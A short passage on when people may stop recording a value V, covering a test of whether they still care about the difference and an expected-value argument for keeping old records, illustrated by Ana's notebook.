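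A fair test is to show people complete histories that differ only in the disputed feature, and ask whether they would still care about the difference if recording it took no resources. If they wouldn't, they can drop the feature from V. If they would, but recording it takes more resources than it is worth to them, they can reasonably stop, as long as they admit that they still hold the value but no longer measure it. Otherwise, a later reader of the accounts may think the missing column means that nobody broke a promise.

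People have a reason to keep old records even after they drop a value V, because they can't recreate the evidence if they later change their minds. If there is a one in ten chance that Ana will want her notebook later, and not having it would then cost her €1,000, it is worth paying up to €100 to keep it.
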